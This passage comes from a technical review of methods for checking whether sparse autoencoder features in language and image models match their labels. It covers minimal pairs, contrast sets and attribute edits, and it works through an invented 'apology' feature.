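Here *aᵢ*(*x*′) is the feature's score on the paraphrase and *B*(*x*′) is a smoothed average score of the features just below the cutoff. The penalty is zero once *aᵢ*(*x*′) exceeds *B*(*x*′) by the margin *γ*, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight. On new texts, the repair raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 with little loss of reconstruction quality. Sensitivity rose by only 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B.

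Part of the GPT-2 gain came from features firing more often in general. In a separate check, the share of rare features that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text also rose, from 0.452 to 0.507. Anyone who adopts the repair should therefore also measure false alarms, where a feature fires on text that lacks the original meaning.

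These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with width and rose when more features were active at once. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether width or the number of active features matters more in general. Huang, Jiang and colleagues used much narrower dictionaries and averaged activations over a whole text before applying the SAE, whereas Tian and colleagues looked at single tokens. The averaging is a weakness because SAEs learn from single-token activations and are normally applied to them. The cutoff explanation is plausible for TopK SAEs, but researchers still need to confirm it at the token level in larger models.

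### Making the instances unusual

The tests so far use fairly ordinary text. Tian and colleagues even told GPT-4.1-mini not to introduce any kind of variation that was absent from the examples, which makes for a fair test of the feature but leaves unusual instances out. To reach those, a researcher has to start from the label and vary the form of expression on purpose. For the invented "apology" feature, the new instances could include:

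| Variation | Invented instance |
|---|---|
| Another language | Es tut mir leid, dass ich deine Vase zerbrochen habe. |
| Misspelling | im rly srry i brok ur vase |
| Code | `# I broke the login page last night. My fault, please forgive me.` |
| Indirect expression | You deserved better from me, and I should have told you the truth. |
| Image | a photo of a handwritten note that reads "Forgive me for the vase" |

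In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found that their Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, after they had removed any English in brackets. It had the highest average activation of all features on each of these sentences. The feature also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Both results are evidence against the rival label "the English words *Golden Gate Bridge*". But an encyclopedia's opening sentence is among the easiest instances to recognize, and the researchers called the test a basic check. In Karne's later test, features often failed on translations.

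Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which the company describes as preliminary work, reports a more demanding case. A feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages also fired on the eyes of a face drawn with keyboard characters, and on the circles that served as eyes in SVG, a code format for drawings. The researchers had removed all comments that might have identified the parts. The feature did not fire on a lone "@", but it did when earlier lines had established the outline of a head. It stopped firing when the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face.

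A language model reads from left to right, so at that point it could not have identified the symbols as eyes. Similarly, in a dog that a person had drawn in SVG, no nose feature fired when the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, but one did after the researchers reversed the order. A researcher who tested only the first version would have recorded a miss that reveals little about the feature. Order also matters for an apology such as "That was me", which is an apology only after somebody has asked who broke the vase, so the test has to include that question before the reply.

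Some misses on unusual inputs may also come from the model's limits. If Gemma 2 2B can't interpret a badly misspelled sentence, the researcher can't expect any of its features to fire on the apology in it. The researcher can check this roughly by asking the model whether the writer is apologising, and can separately record the inputs it gets wrong.

Each variation also needs its own score, for the same reason that apologies with and without "sorry" did. How a miss should be interpreted depends on the claim being tested. The specification for "apology" covers English sentences from emails, letters and text messages, so a miss on the German sentence shows a limit of the label but doesn't refute the claim. A miss on the misspelled text message counts fully against the claim because that message falls within the specification.

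## Minimal pairs and contrast sets that separate a concept from its cues

Testing a feature on new apologies shows how often it fires, but not which part of an apology makes it fire. Minimal pairs let a researcher measure the effects of the apology and the word "sorry" separately, by changing one and keeping the rest of the sentence the same.

### From speech sounds to text classifiers

Linguists use minimal pairs to find out which differences in sound matter in a language. "Pat" and "bat" differ only in their first sound but mean different things, so the contrast between *p* and *b* distinguishes words in English.

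For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of unseen originals but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones. Guessing would get about half right. Classifiers trained only on the originals relied partly on cues such as mentions of a film's genre. Training the network on both kinds of review raised its accuracy to 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the rewritten ones.

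Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, extended the pair to a group. A contrast set *C*(*x*) around an input *x* is a sample of inputs *x*′ that lie close to *x*, each with its correct answer *y*′:

$$C(x)\subseteq\{(x',y') : d(x,x')<\varepsilon\}$$

Here *d* is a measure of distance and *ε* is a small limit. In practice, the researchers relied on expert judgement to decide what counts as close. Experts made small edits to test inputs from ten existing datasets, and most of these edits changed the correct answer.

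One of the programs tested was a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase modifies "talks". Editing the sentence to "They demanded talks with great urgency" makes the phrase modify "demanded" instead. The parser got 95.7% of grammatical links right on a standard benchmark, but it handled both the original and the edited sentence correctly in only 17.3% of 150 sets.

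To check whether the edited inputs were just harder, the researchers also tested themselves on examples their colleagues had written. On film reviews, their accuracy was 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after, while the classifier's fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. These classifiers are much weaker than current models, but the results show that a model can score well on ordinary test data while relying on cues.

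To test a feature this way, a researcher compares whether the feature fires with whether its label applies, instead of comparing a classifier's answer with the correct answer. A mismatch may only mean that the feature's label is wrong, whereas a classifier's wrong answer counts against the classifier.

### Crossing the concept with its strongest cue

The specification for "apology" already calls for apologies and other sentences, with and without "sorry". But if the apologies with "sorry" were mostly text messages and those without it mostly formal letters, a difference in firing could come from the style. A two-by-two grid avoids this by deriving all four versions from one seed sentence:

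| Invented versions of one seed | With "sorry" | Without "sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | I'm sorry I broke your vase yesterday. | Forgive me, I broke your vase yesterday. |
| No apology | I'm sorry someone broke your vase yesterday. | I heard someone broke your vase yesterday. |

All four sentences have seven words, the same topic and a similar structure. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Take seeds from the population named in the specification.
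2. Choose the cue. It should be common in the feature's strongest examples and rare in other text.
3. Write the three missing versions of each seed, and keep length, topic and syntax as constant as possible. Do this without looking at activations, because Gardner and colleagues warn that watching a model's outputs while editing biases the set towards that model's quirks.
4. Ask people who did not write the sentences whether the label applies to each one and whether it sounds natural. Remove the sentences that fail. In a second task on pairs of sentences, Kaushik and colleagues had three other workers check each edited pair, and they discarded about 9% of the data.
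5. Run the model, apply the threshold and token rule from the specification, and record the results for each seed.

Most of the edits in Gardner and colleagues' datasets took one to three minutes each. At that rate, three edits for each of 50 seeds would take 2.5 to 7.5 hours, plus time for checking.

Suppose the invented feature fires as follows on 50 seeds:

| Sentences on which the feature fires (invented) | With "sorry" | Without "sorry" |
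|---|---|---|
| Apology | 48 of 50 (96%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| No apology | 41 of 50 (82%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |

The effect of the apology is the difference between the two rows, averaged over the columns. The effect of the word is the difference between the two columns, averaged over the rows. In percentage points:

$$\text{effect of the apology}=\frac{(96-82)+(24-2)}{2}=18$$

$$\text{effect of the word}=\frac{(96-24)+(82-2)}{2}=76$$

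If we treat the 200 results as independent, each effect has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so chance can't explain the gap between them. The feature also fails the specification because it fires on only 24% of the apologies without "sorry", where the pass mark was 80%, and on 82% of the non-apologies with "sorry", where the limit was 10%.

The same feature would look more accurate on ordinary text. Suppose that 48 of 50 apologies contain "sorry" and that 1 of 50 other texts does. At the rates in the grid, the feature would fire on about 46.6 of the apologies (48 × 0.96 + 2 × 0.24) and on 1.8 of the other texts (1 × 0.82 + 49 × 0.02), so it would be right on about 95 of the 100 texts. On the grid it is right on only 118 of 200 sentences, or 59%, because half of those sentences are either apologies without "sorry" or non-apologies with it, and both are rare in ordinary text.

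The sentence about someone else breaking the vase expresses sympathy, so firing on it also fits the label "regret or sympathy". To separate this label from "the word *sorry*", the researcher can make 25 of the cell's 50 sentences express sympathy and use "sorry" as an ordinary adjective in the other 25, as in "Your vase was in a sorry state yesterday". If the feature fires on 41 of the 50, at least 16 of those sentences use the ordinary adjective, where "regret or sympathy" predicts no firing.

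### Scoring whole pairs

A feature that fires on every sentence and a feature that never fires each get half of the sentences in the grid right. If the researcher scores pairs instead, both features get zero on pairs that differ in whether somebody apologises, because a correct result requires the feature to fire on one sentence and not the other.

Gardner and colleagues apply the same principle to whole sets with a measure called contrast consistency, which counts a set as correct only if the prediction for every member is correct. A feature that fires at random half the time would be correct on 50% of single sentences, 25% of pairs and about 6% of sets of four.

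The invented feature stays inactive on only 9 of the 50 sentences that contain "sorry" without an apology, so it can get all four versions right for at most 9 seeds, or 18%. The true number could be lower, even zero, because the cell totals don't show how many of those 9 seeds are among the 12 whose apology without "sorry" activated the feature. To find out, the researcher needs to keep the results for each seed.

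A looser scoring rule counts a pair as correct whenever the activation is higher on the apology, but activations of 5.1 and 5.0 would then pass even if both set off an alarm.

### Linguistic pairs applied to SAE features

Linguists already had large collections of minimal pairs when researchers began to study SAE features. A widely used one, BLiMP, matches well-formed English sentences with ill-formed ones that differ as little as possible. It was originally built to test whether a language model gives the well-formed sentence the higher probability, which is a test of the model's output rather than its features.

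In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) built minimal pairs specifically to study model features. The pairs cover 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, from plural nouns to politeness. For each phenomenon, they wrote five pairs by hand, used language models to expand these to 50 and then edited them. One sentence in each pair contains the phenomenon, and the other is a minimal edit that removes it. They ran the pairs through Llama-3.1-8B and an SAE for each of its 32 layers.

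They score features on pairs. Let *a* be the number of pairs in which the feature fires only on the sentence with the phenomenon, *b* the number in which it fires on both sentences, and *c* the number in which it fires on neither. Their two scores are then:

$$\text{sufficiency}=\frac{a}{a+c},\qquad \text{necessity}=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Sufficiency estimates how often adding the phenomenon activates an inactive feature, and necessity estimates how often removing it deactivates an active one. The selected English features averaged 0.73 to 0.79 for sufficiency and 0.80 to 0.87 for necessity, depending on the area of linguistics. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same pairs to select the features and to score them.

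Neither formula counts the pairs in which the feature fires only on the edited sentence. A feature that was right on 25 pairs and reversed on the other 25 would score 100% on both formulas. An earlier step that drops features with a small average difference between the paired sentences should remove most such cases, but counting the reversed pairs as errors is safer.

More seriously, the edits usually remove the phenomenon together with the word that marks it. For the linking verb "be", one pair is "My grandmother was a nurse" and "My grandmother worked as a nurse". A feature that responds to the word "was" would pass. If the invented "apology" feature were tested on pairs that each matched an apology containing "sorry" with a sentence that had neither, it would fire on 48 of the apologies and 1 of the other sentences. Its sufficiency would be at least 96% and its necessity at least 98%,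 even though it responds mostly to the word "sorry".

For three of the phenomena, Jing and colleagues also tested sentences with similar-looking constructions. Their past-tense feature fired on all 80 past-tense sentences and on none of the 320 sentences with words ending in "-er", "-ing", "-less" or "-ness". This is good evidence that the feature doesn't respond to word endings in general, but it could still respond to the letters "-ed". To rule that out, a researcher would need to test words such as the adjective "wicked" and the irregular past-tense verb "went".

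Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, came closer to the full grid. They looked for features that respond to five kinds of reasoning in the model Qwen3.5-9B-Base. One was backtracking, in which a writer gives up one plan and tries another, often after the word "wait". A writer can backtrack without that cue, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". The cue also appears in sentences with no backtracking, such as "Please wait by the entrance".

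For each kind of reasoning, they chose one feature from each SAE and fixed its cutoff. They then ran the features on original passages, rewrites without the cues, rewrites that kept the cues but not the reasoning, and unrelated text. These four sets of text match the four cells of the grid, except that the unrelated text did not come from the same seeds.

They compared two SAEs that encode single tokens with a new type that averages the model's activations over a passage before encoding it. With the cues removed, the backtracking feature in the best of the new SAEs still detected 66% of the passages, while the features in both token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. Yet one of the token-level SAEs had the highest recall on the original reasoning passages, so a ranking based on ordinary text would have put it first even though its backtracking feature almost never fired without the cues.

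The token-level SAEs may still have a better feature for backtracking. The researchers chose features by their response to reasoning passages that probably contained the usual cues, which could favour features that track the cues. If the selection step also included passages without those cues, other features might be chosen.

Wang and colleagues also average two of their rates, detection of cue-free reasoning and rejection of passages with only the cues. This average can hide differences that are visible in the separate rates. A feature that never fires gets 0% on detection and 100% on rejection, while a feature that fires on everything gets the reverse, so both average 50%.

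Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, used BLiMP's pairs to look for features that detect ungrammatical sentences. In six models, they ranked SAE features by how much more active they were on the ill-formed sentence than on the well-formed one. They then switched off the top features and checked three predictions:

- The ill-formed sentences should become more probable.
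- The well-formed sentences should hardly change.
- The effect on the ill-formed sentences should be larger than the effect on the well-formed ones.

The first prediction held for many of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, but the other two often failed. All three held with statistical significance for only one phenomenon, in GPT-2. Switching off only the highest-ranked feature usually affected the well-formed sentences too.

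Hardy and Padó suggest that the features often carry information about general fluency. An ill-formed sentence is usually an unlikely sequence of words, so a feature for unlikely wording could rank highly without responding to grammar. They also do not rule out that the SAEs or their ranking missed better features. A large average difference in a feature's activation between the two halves of a pair shows that the feature responds to something that differs between them, but this may not be the difference the author intended.

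### Differences the author did not plan or think of

Some differences are plain mistakes. One pair in *LinguaLens* changes "He was able to stabilize the situation" to "He was able to stable the situation", and another changes "the blue notebook" to "blue notebook". The first edit was meant to remove a verb ending, but it also makes the sentence ungrammatical, so a feature for grammatical errors would respond to it. These pairs remained even though the guidelines required grammatical sentences and volunteers reviewed the items.

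Changing the concept can also change other parts of the sentence. In the vase grid, "I" broke the vase in the apologies, and "someone" broke it in the other sentences. A feature for first-person admissions would respond to this difference and so appear to respond to apology. The researcher can't fix this within the seed, but can write other seeds in which both sentences have "I" in the same role. For example, "I'm sorry I bought that vase from you" can be an apology to the seller or a complaint about the vase, depending on the sentence before it.

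Rare words are another source of unplanned differences. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) keeps BLiMP's grammatical contrasts but builds the sentences from words of different frequencies. It is meant for testing whole language models, but the design would also help test features. If a supposed detector of grammatical errors fires on well-formed sentences with rare words, it is probably responding to unusual wording.

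The more ways the two texts in a pair differ, the less the pair can show about any one difference. *CE-Bench* (2025) scores the interpretability of SAEs with 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects, all written by GPT-4.1. The stories in a pair differ in many words and details, so a feature that is active on only one of them could be responding to any of these.

Even flawless pairs test only the differences that somebody thought of. Kaushik and colleagues gave each film review to two workers and compared the places they had edited. The overlap averaged only 25.5%, falling from 41.6% in the shortest reviews to 16.2% in the longest. Two people may express the same idea in different places, so this understates how much they agreed, but one worker's edits don't cover all the ways to reverse a review. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*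 (2021) describes a related problem with training on such edits. A concept often has several reliable signs, and workers who follow simple patterns may change only a few of them.

For this reason, Gardner and colleagues state that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. They can show that a model gets a concept's boundary wrong, but not that it gets the boundary right. A feature that passes the grid for "sorry" might still depend on the word "I" or on a polite tone. Crossing the apology with three cues would take 16 versions of each seed, so building a separate grid for each cue is usually more practical. It also helps to have a second person propose cues. Automated editing can add more pairs, though it has side effects. A language model can search for cues that neither person considered, for instance by inserting words into unrelated text.

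### When the word is the concept

Some features can fail a word swap without being faulty. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a grammatical feature should respond to its contrast whatever words are used, but a feature for a particular word need not respond once that word is replaced.

If the label is "the word *sorry*", the invented feature should fire on both groups that contain the word and on neither of the others. It behaves as the label predicts on 176 of the 200 sentences, or 88%, compared with 59% for the label "apology". The new label is much better, but it doesn't explain why the feature fired on 12 apologies without the word or failed to fire on 9 non-apologies with it. The 12 may share another word, such as "forgive", which the label should then include. Because the researcher chose the new label after seeing these results, it needs testing on new sentences. Sentences containing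 "SORRY", "srry" and "sorrow" would help show whether the feature responds to the word in any spelling or to a particular token.

For some concepts, one cell of the grid has to stay empty. A sentence can't contain the linking verb "be" without containing some form of "be", so the concept never appears without its cue. The cue can still appear without the concept, as in "My grandmother was running", where "was" is an auxiliary verb. If the feature fires as strongly on that sentence as on "My grandmother was a nurse", the label "linking verb" is too narrow, and "forms of *be*" would fit better.

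## Editing one attribute of an input and measuring the feature's response

The vase grid uses sentences written for the test, which may be simpler and more alike than real text. To measure how much an attribute affects the feature in real text, a researcher can take several hundred existing emails, change only that attribute in each, and average the change in the feature's activation. This average estimates the attribute's causal effect on the activation, provided the two versions of each email differ only in that attribute.

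### The average effect of an attribute

Unedited texts can't provide this estimate, because attributes tend to occur together. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Suppose the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos than the positive ones. The difference between the two groups' average scores then includes the effect of the typos, and can be large even if the reward model ignores sentiment.

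Their definition of an average effect carries over from rewards to activations. Let *a*(*x*) be the feature's activation on a text, *X*(1) a text with the attribute, and *X*(0) the same text without it:

$$\text{average effect}=\mathbb{E}\left[a(X(1))-a(X(0))\right]$$

This average combines the effect of removing the attribute from texts that have it with the effect of adding it to texts that lack it, and the two can differ. Suppose the invented "apology" feature fires on 80% of emails with an apology and on 20% of the same emails after editors remove the apology. Adding an apology to other emails raises the firing rate from 5% to 35%. The effects are 60 and 30 percentage points. If one email in ten contains an apology, the average effect is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 30 = 33 points. The gap might arise because the editors used "sorry" less often than the original writers did, so a researcher should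 report both effects.

Edits can answer three different questions about a feature:

- Does it move at all? The average size of the change, ignoring its sign, answers this. It needs comparing with the change after a plain paraphrase, because activations often shift a little whenever the wording changes.
- Does it move in the right direction? This takes the average signed change. If a feature rises by 10 on half of the texts and falls by 10 on the other half, the average size of the change is 10 but the signed average is zero.
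- Does it move only for this attribute? To find out, the researcher has to edit other attributes as well, such as politeness or length, and check that the feature stays where it was.

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) collected human edits that suit all three questions, although they used them to study sentiment classifiers. Crowd workers took 2,299 restaurant reviews and changed what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, while trying to keep the rest constant. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" could become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The collection grew to 15,089 texts, each judged by five workers. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the chosen aspect had reached its intended value. Workers often had to rewrite much of a review to reach that value, so many of the edits were far from minimal.

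The table gives the average change in the overall rating, on a scale of one to five stars, when an aspect goes from negative to positive. The classifier is a version of the language model BERT.

| Aspect edited | Change in human ratings | Change in the classifier's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The classifier responds to food about as much as people do, but it responds more strongly than they do to service and ambiance. An overall rating should depend on all four aspects, whereas an SAE feature labelled "food quality" should respond only to the food edits, which the same reviews could test.

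### Paired images for testing SAE features

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used attribute edits to test SAE features in image models. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2, which each turn a picture into a list of numbers. They then built two sets of paired images with the image editor Flux2.

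The first set, synCUB, starts from photographs of birds with human annotations of details such as leg colour and breast pattern. The editor receives one photograph to change and a second that shows the desired attribute. It might turn a solid breast into a spotted one while keeping the bird, pose and background the same. The second set, synCOCO, starts from everyday scenes and removes every instance of one kind of object, such as cars or umbrellas. It never adds objects, because doing so would often produce implausible scenes.

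| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept after checks | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or objects edited in the pairs | 43 | 79 |

Before using the pairs, the researchers had to decide which features represent each attribute. Since an SAE may split one attribute among several features, they match each attribute to a small group, using the original photographs:

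1. Record for every photograph which features are above zero.
2. Choose the feature whose firings best match the photographs with the attribute. The recommended score, F₀.₅, penalises false alarms more heavily than misses.
3. Set aside the photographs that this feature covers, and choose the next feature for those that remain.
4. Stop at three features, or earlier if another feature no longer improves the match.

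The group counts as active if any feature in it fires. This works when the features cover different varieties of an attribute, such as horses in fields and horses with riders. It works less well for the researchers' example, in which one feature responds to stripes and another to bellies, because the group would also fire on a plain belly.

An edit from a solid to a spotted breast should switch the "spotted" group on and the "solid" group off. Let *g*(*x*) be 1 if a group is active on image *x* and 0 otherwise, and let *x̂* be the edited image. The signed responses for one pair are:

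$$\delta_{\text{add}}=g_{\text{add}}(\hat{x})-g_{\text{add}}(x),\qquad \delta_{\text{rem}}=g_{\text{rem}}(\hat{x})-g_{\text{rem}}(x)$$

Each is 1, 0 or −1. Averaging them over all pairs gives Δ_add and Δ_rem, and the targeted attribute perturbation alignment score (TAPAScore) is the difference:

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose that in 100 pairs, the "spotted" group switches on 45 times and off 5 times, so Δ_add is 0.40. The "solid" group switches off 35 times and on 5 times, so Δ_rem is −0.30. The TAPAScore is then 0.70, out of a possible 2. On synCOCO the maximum is 1, because the edits add nothing and Δ_add is therefore set to zero.

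Because the responses are signed, switches in the wrong direction lower the group's score. A score near zero is ambiguous, because the group may never fire, may fire on every input, or may switch in both directions equally often.

Klotz and colleagues used a separate measure for the third question, whether a group responds only to changes in its own attribute. They counted how often groups switched when an edit was supposed to leave their matched attributes unchanged. The average was 12% on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They consider this low, but at 21%, an edit would switch about eight out of 40 groups that should have stayed the same. Groups that are inactive before and after an edit also count as stable, which lowers the average. Some of the switches may come from edits that changed more than intended, so the features may not be responsible for the full 21%.

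### Why a better match can come with a worse response

Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better, but their features could respond less reliably to the edits. A larger dictionary has more features that could match an attribute by chance, and even untrained SAEs had higher matching scores at larger sizes. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the untrained SAE's score at each size. After this correction, the matching score for TopK SAEs on CLIP with the bird images still improved up to 2,048 features, while the TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, the TAPAScores of three of the four SAE designs also fell at the largest sizes, while matching scores remained high.

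In a TopK SAE with 2,048 features, the four strongest images for a feature labelled "sports ball" were all related to tennis, but only two clearly showed a ball. The feature may therefore respond to tennis rather than to balls. It can still match the annotation well, because photographs of tennis courts and players often include balls. If an editor removes the ball from such a photograph, a feature for tennis should keep firing.

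The decline with size was milder with DINOv2, and one design, the Matryoshka SAE, had its best TAPAScores on the bird images at the largest sizes. All the SAEs tested were also far smaller than the million-feature SAEs for language models. The results are therefore stronger evidence that matching can't replace an edit test than that any particular dictionary size is best.

*CE-Bench*, the benchmark of contrasting stories, instead gave SAEs for Gemma 2 2B higher scores as their width rose from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. But it measures the largest absolute difference that any feature shows between two stories, whether or not that feature's label fits the contrast. A wider SAE has more features that could show a large difference, which may explain part of the rise.

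Klotz and colleagues also compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Of the five kinds of score they evaluated, only their matching score and the TAPAScore reliably distinguished the trained SAEs from the other two. The TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for both. One established score was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. A useful score has to pass this check, but passing doesn't show that it can detect a wrong label, because trained SAEs also contain mislabelled features, such as a feature for tennis labelled "sports ball".

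### Attribute edits on text features

Studies that edit attributes in text have mostly measured the outputs of whole models, and the tests on features are smaller. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a direction in a model's activations that is meant to distinguish formal from casual wording. For each of ten events, one person described a good and a bad outcome, each in a formal and a casual version, making 40 sentences in total. None of these sentences were used to determine the direction.

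The direction ordered the formal and casual versions correctly for nine of the ten good outcomes and nine of the ten bad ones. Only about 0.5% of comparable random directions did at least as well. This is fair evidence that the direction tracks formality whether the news is good or bad. But with only one writer and ten events, the result could still depend on that writer's idea of casual English. The direction could also respond more to sentiment than to formality, which a researcher could check by comparing the good and bad outcomes within each style.

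The invented "apology" feature needs a similar check, such as replacing "vase" with "lamp" while leaving the apology unchanged. If this edit changes the feature's activation as much as removing the apology does, the feature isn't responding specifically to the apology.

### When an edit changes more than its target

All these estimates assume that the edit changed the intended attribute and nothing else. Klotz and colleagues tested this more thoroughly than most. They used a classifier to flag suspicious image pairs for human review. For synCOCO, they also reviewed 2,504 pairs that the classifier had passed and rejected 36%, mostly because part of the object remained. Every pair left in synCOCO has therefore passed a human check. For synCUB, they reviewed only the flagged pairs. In a later blind check of 150 unflagged synCUB pairs, they rejected 10.7%, so roughly a tenth of the unflagged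 pairs in that set are probably faulty.

With text, a language model usually does the editing, and it may change more than the intended attribute. For example, when asked to remove an apology from an email, it may also correct the spelling, shorten the sentences and make the tone more formal. If the feature's response then drops, any of these changes could be responsible.

Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice. For a text *x* that has the attribute, write Re(*x*, 0) for a rewrite that removes it and Re(*x*, 1) for one that puts it in. The usual estimate compares the original with one rewrite, while theirs compares two texts that have both been through the rewriter:

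$$\text{single rewrite: } a(x)-a(\mathrm{Re}(x,0))$$

$$\text{double rewrite: } a(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(x,0),1))-a(\mathrm{Re}(x,0))$$

Suppose a researcher measures the average activation of the invented "apology" feature on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Version of the emails (invented) | Apology | Rewriter's style | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | no | 80 |
| Rewritten without the apology | no | yes | 50 |
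| Rewritten again with an apology | yes | yes | 60 |

Removing the apology in one rewrite lowers the feature's response by 30 points. A second rewrite that restores the apology but keeps the rewriter's style raises it by only 10. The apology therefore accounts for 10 points, and the rewriter's style accounts for the other 20, which is the gap between the two versions that contain an apology.

Reber and colleagues measured how starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, where the true effect is presumably zero. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, and GPT-4o corrected the typos whenever it rewrote a review. One review scored −7.6 originally, −5.6 after a rewrite that started with a consonant, and −5.6 after a second rewrite that restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the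 score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the dataset, the errors from the single rewrite and from a plain comparison of the two groups of reviews grew with the number of typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews cost about $60.

The method is accurate under two assumptions, the first being that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Relying on this assumption is a serious problem when testing labels, because a rewriter may write "sorry" whenever it adds an apology and delete it whenever it removes one. The cue then changes along with the concept, as in most *LinguaLens* pairs, and a second rewrite doesn't help. The researcher has to instruct the rewriter to apologise without "sorry" in half the cases and report the two halves separately.

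There is some evidence that a rewriter's side effects depend on its instructions. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) counted how often its rewriter added a hedging word just before a number, unit or comparison. The rewriter did this in 26.3% and 22.9% of rewrites under two conditions, and in fewer than 10% under all the others. These results show that side effects need to be measured separately for each instruction, although the conditions are not the two directions of one edit.

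The second assumption is that the rewriter's side effects add to the effect of the attribute without altering it. SAE features can violate this because their activations can't fall below zero. If the rewriter's formal style alone reduces the feature's activation to zero on both rewrites, the estimated effect is zero even though the apology affected the activation on the original emails. A researcher can spot this by checking whether the feature is still active on the second rewrite.

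The edits themselves still need checking. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models as judges of text, rewrites attributes that should not affect a judgement. It divides the resulting change in scores into the intended change, accidental changes to the quality being judged, other side effects and noise. The edits can be imperfect as long as the accidental parts are small compared with the intended one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has two language models rate each edit from 1 to 10 for whether it made the intended change and preserved the rest. One of them, GPT-5-mini, also writes the edits and may miss flaws typical of its own writing, so the second judge is a useful safeguard.

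Some side effects of an edit, such as a change in length, are easy to measure. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) changed the politeness of real prompts and kept only pairs of similar length, which left 15,961 pairs. This removes length as an explanation, but it also discards prompts in which being polite takes many more words, so the estimate applies to a narrower population than the original prompts.

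### Attributes that can't change alone

Some attributes can't be changed without changing something else. Making "Please send me the report" urgent requires adding something, such as a deadline, a word like "immediately" or an exclamation mark. The researcher therefore has to decide whether the feature's response to the added text itself counts as part of the effect of urgency.

One option is to measure the effect of the attribute together with whatever normally accompanies it. *Text-Transport* (2023) calls this the natural effect and uses optimism as its example. Optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, so the effect of optimism without that emotion may be hard to interpret. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) instead estimates the effect of the attribute alone, averaged over all possible variations of the rest of the text. This requires a good description of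 the rest of the text, which can only be approximate. For example, if the description omits exclamation marks, the estimated effect of urgency may include their effect.

Whether to measure the natural effect or the isolated effect depends on how someone will use the feature. The natural effect is enough to predict how a feature labelled "urgency" will behave on ordinary emails. But it can't distinguish "urgency" from the rival label "deadlines and exclamation marks", because all three change together. The isolated effect is closer to what the label describes.

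In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) draw up a causal graph that specifies which attributes influence which others. After changing one attribute, they update those that depend on it, and a language model writes a new text from the updated attributes. If urgency shortens messages in the graph, the urgent version will be shorter, and the shortening counts as part of the effect. They consider human edits like those in *CEBaB* to give only approximations of such an effect. The effects they measure are exact for the artificial texts, but apply to real emails only if the graph describes how people write emails.

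Statistical adjustment can replace an edit. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) represents each text as a list of numbers and removes the part related to the target attribute, so that the remainder can control for everything else in the text. But if the target attribute is urgency and certain words always accompany it, this step removes those words from the control too, and the adjustment can't separate their effect from that of urgency. Another substitute is to find a real text that has the desired value of the attribute and matches the original text on the others. In *CEBaB*, this matching predicted the effects of human edits better than most of the more elaborate explanation methods.

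Varying how the attribute appears is often a better test of the label. A researcher can make the same request urgent with a deadline in one version, capital letters in another and a warning about the consequences in a third. If the feature's activation rises for all three, no single cue can explain the result, but if it rises only for the capitals, the label "urgency" is wrong.

A researcher can sometimes change the attribute by editing the context instead. "The train leaves at five" is urgent after "It's two minutes to five" but not after "It's just past noon". The sentence about the train is identical in both versions, so the researcher can compare the feature's activation on that sentence alone. If activation is higher in the urgent version, the sentence's own wording can't be the cause, although the feature might still be responding to the earlier mention of a time close to five.

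## Searching for counterexamples with a language model

Minimal pairs and edits test only the cues that somebody has already thought of. A language model can look for others. Given the texts that activate the feature most strongly, it proposes what the feature responds to and writes new texts that would expose a wrong label. It then uses the measured activations on those texts to write better tests.

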